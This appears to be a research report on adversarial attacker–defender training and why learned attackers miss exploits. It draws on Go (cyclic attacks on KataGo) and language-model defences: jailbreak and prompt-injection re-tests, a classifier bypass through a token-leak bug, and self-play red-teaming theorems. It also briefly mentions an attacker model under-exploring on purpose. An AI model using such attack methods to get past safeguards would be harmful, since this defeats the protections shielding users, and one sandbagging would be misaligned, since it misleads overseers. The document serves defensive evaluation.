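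The chess attacker won too rarely to learn how to win, probably from the start of training. Rewards can also become rare later, after a policy has begun to improve. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained bidders in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The most profitable bid is just above the competitor's, and a bid just below the competitor's earns nothing. Some policies improved for a while, then drifted into bidding too low and won so rarely that they had almost no reward from which to learn to bid higher again. In one setting this happened in all three runs. Capping the size of each update prevented the collapse for REINFORCE but not in every run of a more complex algorithm.

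An attack that works only just inside a verifier's detection threshold could collapse in the same way. The attacker's final policy may then be far worse than the best one it found during training, so the operator should save policies throughout and test them all.

### Starting from the previous attack

Training every attacker from scratch takes a lot of compute, so some PSRO variants, including the more efficient version by Zhou and colleagues, start each new attacker from the last one. The new attacker may then try little besides the old attack, which the defender has just trained against, and miss an exploit that would work.

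Suppose an attacker can plant ten kinds of error. An untrained attacker tries each kind 10% of the time. A trained one plants arithmetic errors 99.9% of the time and tries each of the other nine about 0.01% of the time. If one of those nine would succeed half the time it was tried, the untrained attacker would succeed with it once in every 20 attempts and the trained one once in about 18,000. Arithmetic errors still succeed occasionally, so the log contains a steady supply of successes, all of which reinforce the attack that the defender already knows.

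Reusing old data narrows the search in a similar way. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* trains both sides' replies on one set of games played by the current mixtures. In Kuhn poker, which is small enough that those games covered every situation, this worked nearly as well as ordinary PSRO. In Leduc poker, the recorded games left out situations that a better reply would have reached, and exploitability stopped falling well above the level that ordinary PSRO reached. Using the reply under training to choose half of the moves during data collection nearly closed the gap. The stall was visible because exploitability in Leduc can be computed exactly.

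An attacker trained from scratch can miss an exploit because it has to learn to play the game and to beat an expert at the same time. In *NeuPL*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) trained attackers for a video game version of rock-paper-scissors. Players move around a map collecting the three items, see only a small area in front of them, and compare their collections at the end. An attacker with random starting weights learned an effective reply to a mixture of two simple opponents, but failed against mixtures of four or seven stronger ones despite long training. Attackers that inherited the parts of a network responsible for perception and memory, but not its strategy, found exploits against those same mixtures.

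Liu and colleagues also ran PSRO with each reply inheriting a complete policy from the previous round, but the result was as exploitable as when every reply started from random weights. They suspect that the inherited policies never developed skills that carried over to new strategies. The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, can also carry unhelpful history from one round to the next. In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that resetting it every round generally improved results, and that most public implementations they looked at don't reset it.

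A flat learning curve doesn't show whether an attacker has found the best reply or is stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the attack worse. If attackers trained from different starting points end with different success rates against the same defender, all but the best have missed a better attack.

### Training that ends too early

The simplest failure is that the round's training budget runs out while the attack is still improving. Liu and colleagues write that PSRO's replies in complex games are often good but not best responses, because researchers cut training short on schedules they set by hand. This failure is also the easiest to recognise, because the attacker's success rate is still rising when training stops and a longer run raises it further.

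More training does not always help. In one experiment, doubling the training per round from 100,000 to 200,000 gradient steps left the final set of strategies about as exploitable as before. Either something other than the amount of training limited those attackers, or they needed far more than twice as much.

A fixed number of training episodes also achieves less in later rounds, because the defender is stronger and its mixture may contain more strategies. With 100,000 episodes per round, the attacker gets 20,000 against each verifier in an even mixture of five, but 2,000 against each in an even mixture of 50. An attacker that found good replies in the first ten rounds may therefore be undertrained in the thirtieth with the same settings. *Simulation-Free PSRO* deals with this by keeping a limited number of strategies and discarding the weakest. In Leduc poker, removing the limit made the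 results significantly worse.

### A defender drawn at random

In PSRO, the attacker does not observe which defender was drawn from the mixture, so a good attacker may have to infer this during the episode.

Suppose the operator's system picks one of two verifiers with equal odds and uses it for the next ten answers. One verifier catches only arithmetic errors and the other only false citations. An attacker that ignores earlier results gets half of its answers through on average. A better attacker starts with an arithmetic error and switches to false citations if that answer is rejected. It has one answer in ten rejected when it faces the arithmetic verifier and none when it faces the other, so it gets 95% through on average. If the system picked a new verifier for every answer, earlier results wouldn't help, and no attacker limited to these two errors could get more than half through on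 average.

The same effect appears in the video game that Liu and colleagues used. No strategy beats an even mixture in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, but in the video game a later policy beat a mixture of opponents that each collected one item. It did this by watching which items were disappearing and collecting the counter to them.

The attacker should base each move on everything it has observed so far, because it can't directly observe which opponent it is facing. A learned attacker may fail to do this because its memory is too short or because training never teaches it to use that memory. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (2022) scores a reply to a mixture by its average return over random draws of the opponent. A probing move that lowers the attacker's immediate return improves this score only once the attacker has also learned to act on the result, so training may discard the probe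 before then.

To test for this failure, the operator can compare attackers with shorter and longer memories, or start an attacker from policies that already beat each verifier separately. Telling the attacker which verifier it faces is a poor test. When the system picks a new verifier for every answer, an attacker with that information gets every answer through, while one without it gets at most half through, so the gap doesn't show that the second attacker was badly trained.

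### Attacks that the format leaves out

Every learned attacker works within some format, such as a list of permitted moves, a prompt template with blanks to fill, or a limit on how far it may change an image. It cannot find an exploit outside that format, however long it trains. For example, the hold'em program was nearly unexploitable against opponents limited to its own four moves, but it lost heavily to opponents who used other bet sizes.

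An attacker can miss an exploit because the size of its changes is fixed. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers trained against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This attack calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's error, then shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases it. In one example, the shift during training was always 8/255 of the brightness range. The trained classifier stayed accurate against shifts of some sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply at others, including 2/255. An attacker that used only the 8/255 shift would have missed this smaller one. Varying the size during training made the classifiers more robust.

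This failure may not show up in the training log. The attacker trains well, different seeds agree, and even an exact search within the format finds no improvement. Exposing it requires trying attacks that the format cannot express, including handwritten ones.

### Defenders that weaken the attack signal

An attack that relies on information from the defender fails if that information is misleading. Training can make it misleading, as researchers discovered with image classifiers in 2017.

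In adversarial training, the classifier learns from images that an attack has altered to cause errors. Finding the worst alteration takes many steps, so early large-scale work used single-step attacks such as FGSM. These attacks treat the classifier's loss (a measure of its error) as a straight slope and take one large step up it. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that a classifier can achieve a low training loss either by resisting every small alteration or by developing a loss surface so sharply curved around each image that the slope there no longer points towards harmful alterations.

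They tested a classifier that had trained on single-step attacks and compared it with an ordinary one. All alterations had the same maximum size.

| Attack | Errors, ordinary classifier | Errors, adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step (the training attack) | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on a different, undefended classifier | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
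| Small random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The adversarially trained classifier was almost immune to the attack used in training, which had full access to it. An attack computed on another classifier, without any access to this one, did more damage. Replacing the first of two computed steps with a random one also made the attack stronger. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the gradients near the original images had become "worse than random directions" for finding errors. These gradients were larger on average than in the ordinary classifier, so they had not simply vanished.

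The training attack had also become weak in general. The altered images it produced from the adversarially trained classifier fooled the ordinary one only 36.4% of the time, less often than images computed on two other undefended classifiers. So adversarial training had made the attack produce worse images, as well as making the classifier more resistant to a particular kind of altered image.

Their remedy was to compute some of the training attacks on other, fixed classifiers, whose gradients the defender cannot influence. When tested against attacks computed on classifiers not used in training, the defender's highest error rate fell from 40.8% to about 34%. The remedy did not protect against stronger attacks with full access to the defended classifier.

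Later work found that the failure can be sudden. *Fast is better than free* (2020) showed that FGSM training can work with the right settings, but that with others, accuracy against a multi-step attack drops to 0%, which the paper named catastrophic overfitting. According to Teymourian and colleagues, accuracy on FGSM images can rise above accuracy on unaltered ones during this collapse. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same collapse with another single-step attack. Adding noise to the attacks helps, but *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that a leading method of this kind still collapses when larger alterations are permitted.

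Some early work held that multi-step attacks remove the problem, but *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) claimed that classifiers trained on these attacks still weaken them. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) partly supports that claim. It found that some runs of TRADES, a widely used training method, scored far better against a standard multi-step attack than against AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks. It traced the difference to misleading gradients. Only some runs had the problem, so one successful check does not show that a training method is free of it.

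Some warning signs appear before the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few training attacks already reduce the classifier's loss when they should increase it. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradients at the start and end of an attack. In one run, the two began to diverge about 50 batches before the collapse showed in the accuracy.

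A verifier could also weaken an attacker's signal. If it gives graded scores, an attacker can learn from answers that almost pass. Giving every rejected answer the same low score would make the attacker's search much harder without blocking any exploits. A telltale sign of a weakened signal is that an attack which ignores the defender's scores or gradients does better than one that uses them.

A defender has the strongest incentive to make exploits hard to find when the operator recomputes the attack throughout its training, because hindering the search immediately improves the defender's result. In PSRO, the defender trains against a fixed set of finished attacks, so making the next search harder doesn't improve its result. PSRO can still end with a defender whose exploits are hard to find, because it stops when a search fails to find one.

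A capable attacker model might also under-explore on purpose, and the operator could mistake the result for any of the failures above.

### How the stopping rule selects for failure

As with the randomised searches earlier, the risk of a false stop grows with the number of rounds. When the defender has nothing to add, a single missed attack ends the run. If each search independently misses an existing attack with probability q, the chance of a false stop within K rounds is 1 − (1 − q)^K. For q = 0.1, this is 65% after 10 rounds and 88% after 20.

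In practice, q varies with the defender, which makes the selection worse. Suppose nine in ten defenders are easy for this attacker to search, with q = 0.02, and the rest are hard, with q = 0.5. In any round, the chance of a false stop is 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% at an easy defender and 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% at a hard one. Hard defenders therefore account for nearly three quarters of false stops, despite appearing in only a tenth of rounds. False stops are concentrated on defenders that this particular attacker is bad at exploiting, and other attackers may still be able to exploit them.

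In this example, requiring three failed searches before stopping lowers the chance of a false stop in a ten-round run from 51% to about 12%. The chance per round is about 1.25%, because a hard defender survives all three searches 12.5% of the time. Cubing the average miss rate of 6.8% underestimates the risk, giving only 0.03% per round and 0.3% per ten-round run.

Even that 12% holds only if repeated searches of the same defender fail independently. In the video game experiments, Liu and colleagues repeated each setup five times, and the attackers with random starting weights still failed against the strong mixtures. Attackers with inherited skills found exploits in those mixtures, so five failures from the same setup gave little more evidence than a single failure would have.

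How much it helps to repeat the search depends on why the attacker missed the exploit. If it missed by chance, the runs fail independently, but when each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the exploit, ten runs of 100,000 attempts will all miss it 37% of the time. If the exploit lies outside the attack format, every run fails. To estimate exploitability in games too large for exact calculation, *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* trains three attackers with different starting weights and twice the usual budget, and keeps the best. All three use the same learning method, but repeated searches help more when they also differ in format, memory, starting skills and use of the defender's signals.

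NeuPL, the method Liu and colleagues propose, may also have stopped adding strategies while exploits still existed. It trains a set of strategies in one network and adds a new one only when the equilibrium includes the latest. The number of distinct strategies levelled off at 12, even when Liu and colleagues allowed more. They suspect that reliable exploits had become too hard to find, though it was also possible that no better strategy existed.

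### When only the attacker stalls

If the attacker's oracle fails while the defender's still finds improvements, the loop continues with a fixed set of attacks, and each new verifier is a better reply to that set. The restricted value v' cannot rise, because only the defender gains options. The worst-case loss equals v' plus the attacker's shortfall, so a fall in v' makes the defender safer only if the shortfall grows by less than v' falls.

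Suppose the toy verifier starts by picking evenly among its three checks, which limits every attacker to a two-thirds acceptance rate. The attacker has learned to use arithmetic and citation errors but never discovers false assumptions. The defender's oracle then adds a verifier that always checks arithmetic and another that always checks citations. The new restricted equilibrium mixes these two evenly and never checks assumptions. The operator sees the acceptance rate fall from 67% to 50%, while the worst-case loss rises from 67% to 100%.

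The defender had some protection against an attack it had never faced, and further training removed that protection because no attack in the set made it useful. The three-strategy game ended with a similar error when only the attacker's oracle missed strategy 3, and attackers in Go have also stalled. When an attacker stalls this way, the defender's results keep improving, so the run can look more successful than one in which the attacker is still finding exploits.

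The operator can spot a stall by recording which side supplied the new strategies. If only the defender has added any for several rounds, a falling v' shows progress only against old attacks. *Fast is better than free* suggests a further check, from image classification, that takes little compute. Training stops when accuracy against a stronger attack, measured on a small batch of images, collapses. This recovered some of the failed runs, but it requires a stronger attack than the one used in training.

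## New attacks on defenders that had beaten their training attackers

Nobody can compute an exact best response in Go or against a language model. But researchers can test whether new attackers do better against a finished defence than the attackers used in training. In most of the published cases below, the new attackers did much better.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, searches before each move as AlphaZero does. How well it plays depends largely on how many continuations it simulates, called visits. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze KataGo and trained attackers against it. The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and repeated the attack. The next attacker got KataGo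 to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This cyclic attack won 95.7% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits and 72% against the unpatched one at 10 million visits, although the attacker loses to human amateurs. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

### Patching KataGo by hand

From December 2022, KataGo's developer began a small share of the program's training games from positions based on the cyclic attack. The patched networks defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against these networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

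Two of these succeeded against KataGo's December 2023 network. One used a variant of the cyclic attack and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The other found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% at 512 visits. KataGo plays better than the best humans at either setting. In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic attacker's win rate fell to 3% and the other attacker's fell to zero.

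Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic attacker that won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, even though the patch would have appeared to work in tests against the known attacks. The last stage of the attacker's training took 293 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip), less than 1% of the 41,511 used to train the May network. However, it built on an earlier attacker that had taken 3,378 GPU-days to train.

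People can carry out this attack too. After studying the attacker's games, a Go expert on the team beat the December network by hand at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also automated the cycle of attack and patch. They started with the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had beaten and with the original cyclic attacker. In each round they trained the defender against the latest attacker, then froze the defender and trained the attacker against it. Each network continued from its own predecessor's weights. The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

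They stopped training the defender when its win rate levelled off. They stopped training the attacker when it won most games at a chosen level of search or used up a maximum compute budget. They applied this rule loosely and say they had no consistent criterion across rounds.

The attacker usually started training against a defender that searched very little. Each time the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, usually 75%, the defender's number of search visits doubled. The highest number of visits an attacker faced in training therefore shows roughly how far it progressed.

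| Round | Defender's training (GPU-days) | Attacker's training (GPU-days) | Most visits the attacker trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

At 256 visits, each new defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training against, and it typically beat the earlier attackers too. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though these attackers play Go badly, and it remained easy to beat when it used very little search.

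Attacking took 18 times as much compute as defending and became harder in later rounds. The researchers stopped attackers 1 and 2 only because games against a defender with so many visits were slow to generate. They stopped attackers 4 and 5 because progress was slow. From round 6, they no longer expected to reach high levels of search and aimed for about 250 million training steps per attacker.

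Much can depend on such a limit. Attacker 7's training was planned to stop at 200 million steps, but its win rate began to rise noticeably faster at 190 million, so the run was extended to 372 million. Attackers 6 and 8 stopped at about 230 million.

### What a halt in round 5, 6 or 8 would have reported

Attackers 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their own defenders when those defenders used 16 visits or more. A project that stopped at the first such failure would have ended in round 5.

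Its report could have truthfully stated that the defender won more than 95% of games against its last training attacker at 256 visits and typically beat the earlier attackers as well. It could also have stated that a further attacker had trained against the finished defender for 862 GPU-days, three times the compute used in all nine rounds of defence, without learning to beat it at ordinary levels of search. Stopping in round 6 or 8 would have produced the same report, but with about 300 GPU-days instead of 862.

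The defender was easier to exploit than it appeared. Attacker 9, which trained against defender 9, later beat all the defenders, including 5, 6 and 8, even when they used 4,096 visits. The shortfall in round 5 was therefore at least the difference between the win rates of attackers 9 and 5 against defender 5. Any project that saves its old defenders can make this comparison without further training by playing later attackers against them, but it can't do so at the halt because the later attackers don't exist yet.

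Tseng and colleagues think that the three weak attackers had become stuck in local optima, refining the first approach that worked. In their appendix, they are more cautious and allow that beating defenders 5, 6 and 8 may have required longer training. Attackers 6 and 8 may have stopped training too early, but that explanation fits attacker 5 less well, since it trained for nearly as long as attacker 9.

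### Three attacks on the final defender

Besides attacker 9, Tseng and colleagues trained two attackers that had never played defenders 1 to 8. One started from an early version of the original attacker, saved before it learned the cyclic attack. They call it the atari attacker because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, the Go term for a stone that the opponent can capture on the next move. The other started from the finished cyclic attacker and passes on its first few moves, so they call it the stalling attacker.

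| Attacker | Total compute, as a share of the defender's | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 9 | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Atari | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Stalling | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The two fresh attackers exposed a defender that had beaten all eight of its earlier opponents at 512 visits, but failed to do so at 4,096 visits. An operator who ran only these two attacks at 4,096 visits would have estimated the worst-case loss at about 5%, when it was at least 59%. The better of the two attackers therefore had a shortfall of at least 54 percentage points.

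More compute and its starting point may each explain part of attacker 9's advantage. It continued from attacker 8, whose predecessors had trained against the whole series of defenders. But the effect of the starting point was not predictable. Tseng and colleagues had expected the stalling attacker to do better at high search than the atari attacker, because it started from a network that already beat KataGo at high search, but it was hardly better. They also started an attacker from KataGo's own network, which plays far better than any of the attackers, and the new attacker's win rate stayed flat for 50 million steps.

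The learning curves didn't show which attacker would succeed. The atari attacker's progress had stalled by the end of its run, but the original cyclic attacker had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked at high search. Tseng and colleagues therefore don't conclude from the plateau that the atari attacker would never have beaten the defender at high search.

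The shares of compute in the table depend on what each total includes. The 26% for attacker 9 includes every attacker in its line back to the original. The defender's total includes KataGo's ordinary training and all the attackers it trained against. Someone who already had attacker 8 would need only the last 1,005 GPU-days, or 3.6% of the defender's total. For the stalling attacker, someone who already had the original cyclic attacker would need 211 GPU-days, less than 1%.

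When the stalling attacker passes as Black, the defender could win at once by passing too, because White receives points as compensation for moving second. However, one of KataGo's default settings forbids that pass. According to the project's web page, *Iterated adversarial training*, changing the setting defeats this attacker, but training with the changed setting would probably have produced a different one.

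### What the defence achieved

The best known attack on the original network won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. After nine rounds of defence, the best known attack won 59%. Attacking higher levels of search also took more compute than before. The atari attacker needed slightly more than four times the compute to get from 256 to 1,024 visits, whereas the original attacker had quickly generalised to high search once it found its strategy. But the defended network was somewhat weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of games to the original network at 4,096 visits.

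It is doubtful that the defence increased the compute needed for a successful attack at low search. After 500 GPU-days of training, the atari attacker won more than 60% of games at 256 visits. The original attacker had needed more GPU-days to learn to beat the undefended network.

The defender's learning was also narrow. All nine attackers captured a ring of stones, though the ring's size and position varied, as did the shape of the group inside it. Tseng and colleagues write that a human who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all. The defender relearned its defence in each round and still lost to the next variation.

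They also tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network, which judges the board from local patterns. They trained a Go program that used a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. A cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, though the attacker's total compute was more than four times that of this small defender. The original attacker, which had not trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, so at least part of the weakness is common to both types of network.

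### How close this was to PSRO

Tseng and colleagues trained each attacker against a single defender instead of a mixture, and the defender spent most of its training playing itself. The experiment was not PSRO, since they built no payoff table and solved no restricted game. They name PSRO as a method that might automatically find strategies like the cyclic attack and train defenders to resist them.

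Attackers and defenders usually beat all earlier opponents. In a payoff table with that pattern, the equilibrium puts most of its weight on the newest strategies, so PSRO, which chooses opponents by solving a restricted game, might often have chosen much the same ones.

PSRO would have made more difference if each new attacker had started from scratch, which might have kept attackers from inheriting an unproductive approach. But training the original cyclic attacker from scratch took 2,223 GPU-days, so nine such attackers would have taken about 20,000, nearly as much as the 21,681 used to train the original KataGo network. PSRO would also still have needed a way to tell a safe defender from one whose attacker had got stuck, as in round 5.

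### Re-testing defences for language models

Language models face two related kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. Most papers that propose a defence report how often a fixed collection of old attacks or a general-purpose attack algorithm succeeds against it.

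*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 of these defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, all of which proposed an attack, observed how the defended model responded, and revised the attack. One followed gradients computed from the model's weights. Another was a language model that learned by reinforcement which attacks scored well. A third kept a population of attacks and had a language model mutate the better ones. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked by hand that the successes did not come from flaws in the scoring.

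Two of the defences try to keep the model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted material. On a standard set of old attacks, success rates were as low as 1%. The population-based attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In the competition, people produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

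RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, resembles the training loop in this report more closely. Its developers collect attacks, generate more with automated methods, and optimise a protective prompt against them all. The reinforcement-learned attacker succeeded against this defence 98% of the time, and the gradient attack 96%. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in which types of attack worked with and without these prompt-based defences.

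These figures show how weak the original tests were, but not how much compute or access an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of compute to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. Some attacks require the model's weights, some require its output probabilities, and others need only its replies. A defence that fails against an attacker who has the weights may hold up better against one who can only send queries, and the success rates do not form a loss curve for any particular budget. Nasr and colleagues also warn against ranking the defences by these rates, since they tested them on different benchmarks.

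The people in the competition found a successful attack in every scenario they were given, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. But in image classification, simple algorithms found errors far more effectively than people could. Nasr and colleagues describe automated attacks on language models as slow, expensive and routinely worse than expert humans. So when a loop trains a language-model defender against learned attackers, people may find attacks that its oracle misses.

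### Whether these are selected failures

Researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works than one that doesn't. Some defences may have withstood determined attackers without anyone writing it up, so we can't use the 12 failures in 12 cases to estimate how often defences fail.

But the researchers don't appear to have picked easy targets. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, and Nasr and colleagues chose defences to cover a wide range of techniques. Tseng and colleagues report all nine rounds in Go, including those in which the attacker failed, so their results are also free of this kind of selection. Three of the nine defenders held up against the attacker trained to beat them, and all three lost to a later attacker. However, the rounds aren't independent, and they concern one game and one main weakness.

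Selection affects how often we should expect a defence to fail. It matters less for whether we can infer a low worst-case loss from a defence's success against its training attackers, since a single well-documented failure shows that this inference is unsafe. An operator who wants to rely on it needs a reason why their case is different.

### A defence that withstood a long human test

The best candidate for a defender that withstood new attacks is a system from the AI company Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). It places two classifiers around a language model. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the output as it appears and can cut it off. A language model wrote training examples for the classifiers from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. Other training data came from a model prompted to invent attacks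 from descriptions of known techniques.

Sharma and colleagues then invited 405 people, including experienced attackers, to break a prototype, and offered rewards of up to $15,000. Participants had to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A "universal" jailbreak is a single strategy that works on the great majority of such questions. The researchers estimate from usage logs that the total effort was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

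No submission answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unprotected model's, nobody answered more than six. One submission had seemed to succeed completely, but it relied on an error in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the output classifier had flagged the response. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the deployment rather than the classifiers, although a real attacker could still exploit such an error.

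This is much stronger evidence than a defence's score against old attacks, but the result depends on how the test defined success. The attackers extracted some forbidden information, and the prototype would have lost if the attacker's payoff were 1 for any useful answer to any of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues chose the stricter definition because they expect a non-expert to need reliable, detailed help with many steps before becoming dangerous.

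The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions did, perhaps too many for it to count as a permitted defender. Sharma and colleagues later built a version whose refusal rate on ordinary traffic was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unprotected system's. It blocked more than 95% of attacks held out from its training, while the unprotected system blocked 14%. But this version was tested with automated evaluations, not with the thousands of hours of human attacks that the prototype faced.

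Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) develop the system further in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They thank paid attackers recruited through the company HackerOne, the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies, and FAR.AI, the research institute behind the Go experiments, for attacking various versions of it. Outside groups like these are a better source of fresh attackers than the developer's own training methods. Later versions still need their own tests, because a failed attack on one version is weak evidence about the next, as the changing defenders in Go showed.

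Even for the prototype, a test of this size does not rule out a universal jailbreak that a larger group would find. If all 405 people took part, worked independently, and had the same chance of finding one, then no successes is compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance as high as 0.74% per person. At that rate, if a thousand more people made the same effort, about seven of them would succeed, and the chance that none would is less than one in a thousand.

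## Equilibrium claims in red-teaming, prover–verifier and debate training

Several projects that train a language model against an attacker offer a theorem as well as test results. Together, the theorem and the training run suggest this argument:

1. At an equilibrium of the full game, the defender is safe against every attack.
2. Training has reached such an equilibrium.
3. So the trained defender is safe against every attack.

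The projects prove versions of the first premise. The second premise is a claim about a particular training run, and most of the researchers do not fully assert it. Without it, the theorem does not apply to the deployed model.

### A safety theorem for red-teaming

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model as both attacker and defender, a method called Self-RedTeam. The attacker rewrites a seed request to get past the defender's safeguards. The defender answers the rewritten request, and a separate judge model scores the exchange. The idealised game behind the paper's theorem is zero-sum, and the defender earns −1 for an unsafe response and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. A refusal earns 0 because it is safe but unhelpful.

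Their Theorem 1 states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's response to every prompt is safe. Suppose instead that some prompt gets an unsafe response. An attacker could send that prompt every time and keep the defender's reward at −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's average reward at equilibrium is −1. But the defender could raise its reward to 0 against the same attacker by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

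The second step assumes that the judge scores a refusal higher than an unsafe answer. Otherwise the defender would gain nothing by refusing, and the contradiction would disappear. Liu and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that most reward models used in safety training rate helpfulness as well as harm.

The reward in their training runs is more complicated. The defender gains r_harm if its response is harmless and loses r_harm if it is harmful. It also gains r_refusal if it was right to refuse or comply, and loses r_refusal if it was wrong. Refusing a benign prompt therefore scores r_harm − r_refusal, while a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge considers benign scores r_refusal − r_harm. Safe responses score above zero and unsafe ones below zero only if r_harm is larger than r_refusal.

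Liu and colleagues also consider a constrained game in which the defender may not refuse benign prompts, and write that the theorem applies there "verbatim". However, the proof has to change, because it uses a defender that refuses everything, which the constraint forbids. The replacement must refuse every harmful prompt and answer every benign one safely, so the proof must assume that some permitted model can tell harmful prompts from benign ones, however well the attacker disguises them.

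### The approximate version

No training run reaches an exact equilibrium, but the same two steps give a result for approximate ones. Let V be the defender's average reward when both trained sides play, and r(x) its average reward on prompt x. Suppose the attacker could gain at most ε₁ by switching to its best strategy, and the defender at most ε₂. Then

r(x) ≥ V − ε₁ for every prompt x

V ≥ −ε₂

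r(x) ≥ −(ε₁ + ε₂) for every prompt x

If the first line failed for some x, an attacker that always sent x would gain more than ε₁. If the second failed, a defender that refused everything would gain more than ε₂. The third line follows from the other two. The smallest possible value of ε₁ + ε₂ is the pair's exploitability, so the defender's average reward on any prompt is at least minus the exploitability.

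The guarantee weakens gradually. If both gains are at most 0.05, the average reward on every prompt is at least −0.1. If the defender always gives the same response to the same prompt, this bound still rules out unsafe responses, because an unsafe response would score −1.

The operator does not need to know ε₂, because the second line only gives a lower bound on V, and the operator can estimate V directly by playing the two trained sides against each other. All the uncertainty is then in ε₁, which equals the attacker's measured gain plus its shortfall. Suppose V is 0.3 and the attacker has stopped finding better prompts, so its measured gain is zero. If an undiscovered prompt has an average reward of −0.9, then ε₁ is 1.2 and the first line correctly gives a bound of −0.9. But the operator sees a measured gain of zero and may conclude that no prompt scores below 0.3.

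The first premise of the argument therefore shows only that the value of the game is not negative, which is unsurprising when refusing is always safe. Safety against every attack comes from the condition that no attacker can gain by switching, and that condition is what the operator wanted to establish.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee convergence to one. As evidence that training moves toward the equilibrium, they cite the defender's rate of harmless responses, which settles near 100%. That rate measures the defender's success against the attacker it trained with. The runs followed a 300-step schedule and stopped at step 200, whether or not either side could still improve.

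### Safe on average or safe every time

The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, but language models usually sample their responses. For such a defender, the proof shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least zero. A defender that gives an excellent answer half the time and an unsafe one the other half meets that condition.

Even at an exact equilibrium, a defender can have a policy that responds unsafely to some prompts. Suppose there are two prompts. The best possible response to the first is a refusal, worth 0 to the defender. The second has an excellent safe answer, worth 1, and an unsafe one, worth −1. The attacker always sends the first prompt, and the defender always refuses it. If the attacker sent the second, the defender would give the safe or the unsafe answer with equal probability. The attacker would therefore still get 0 on average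 by switching, and the defender can't do better against an attacker that only sends the first prompt, so neither side gains by deviating.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by using subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept that requires the defender to respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The theorem assumes that every prompt has a safe fallback response with a reward of at least zero. An optimal defender gives only responses with the highest available reward, which the fallback guarantees is at least zero, so every response it might give is safe.

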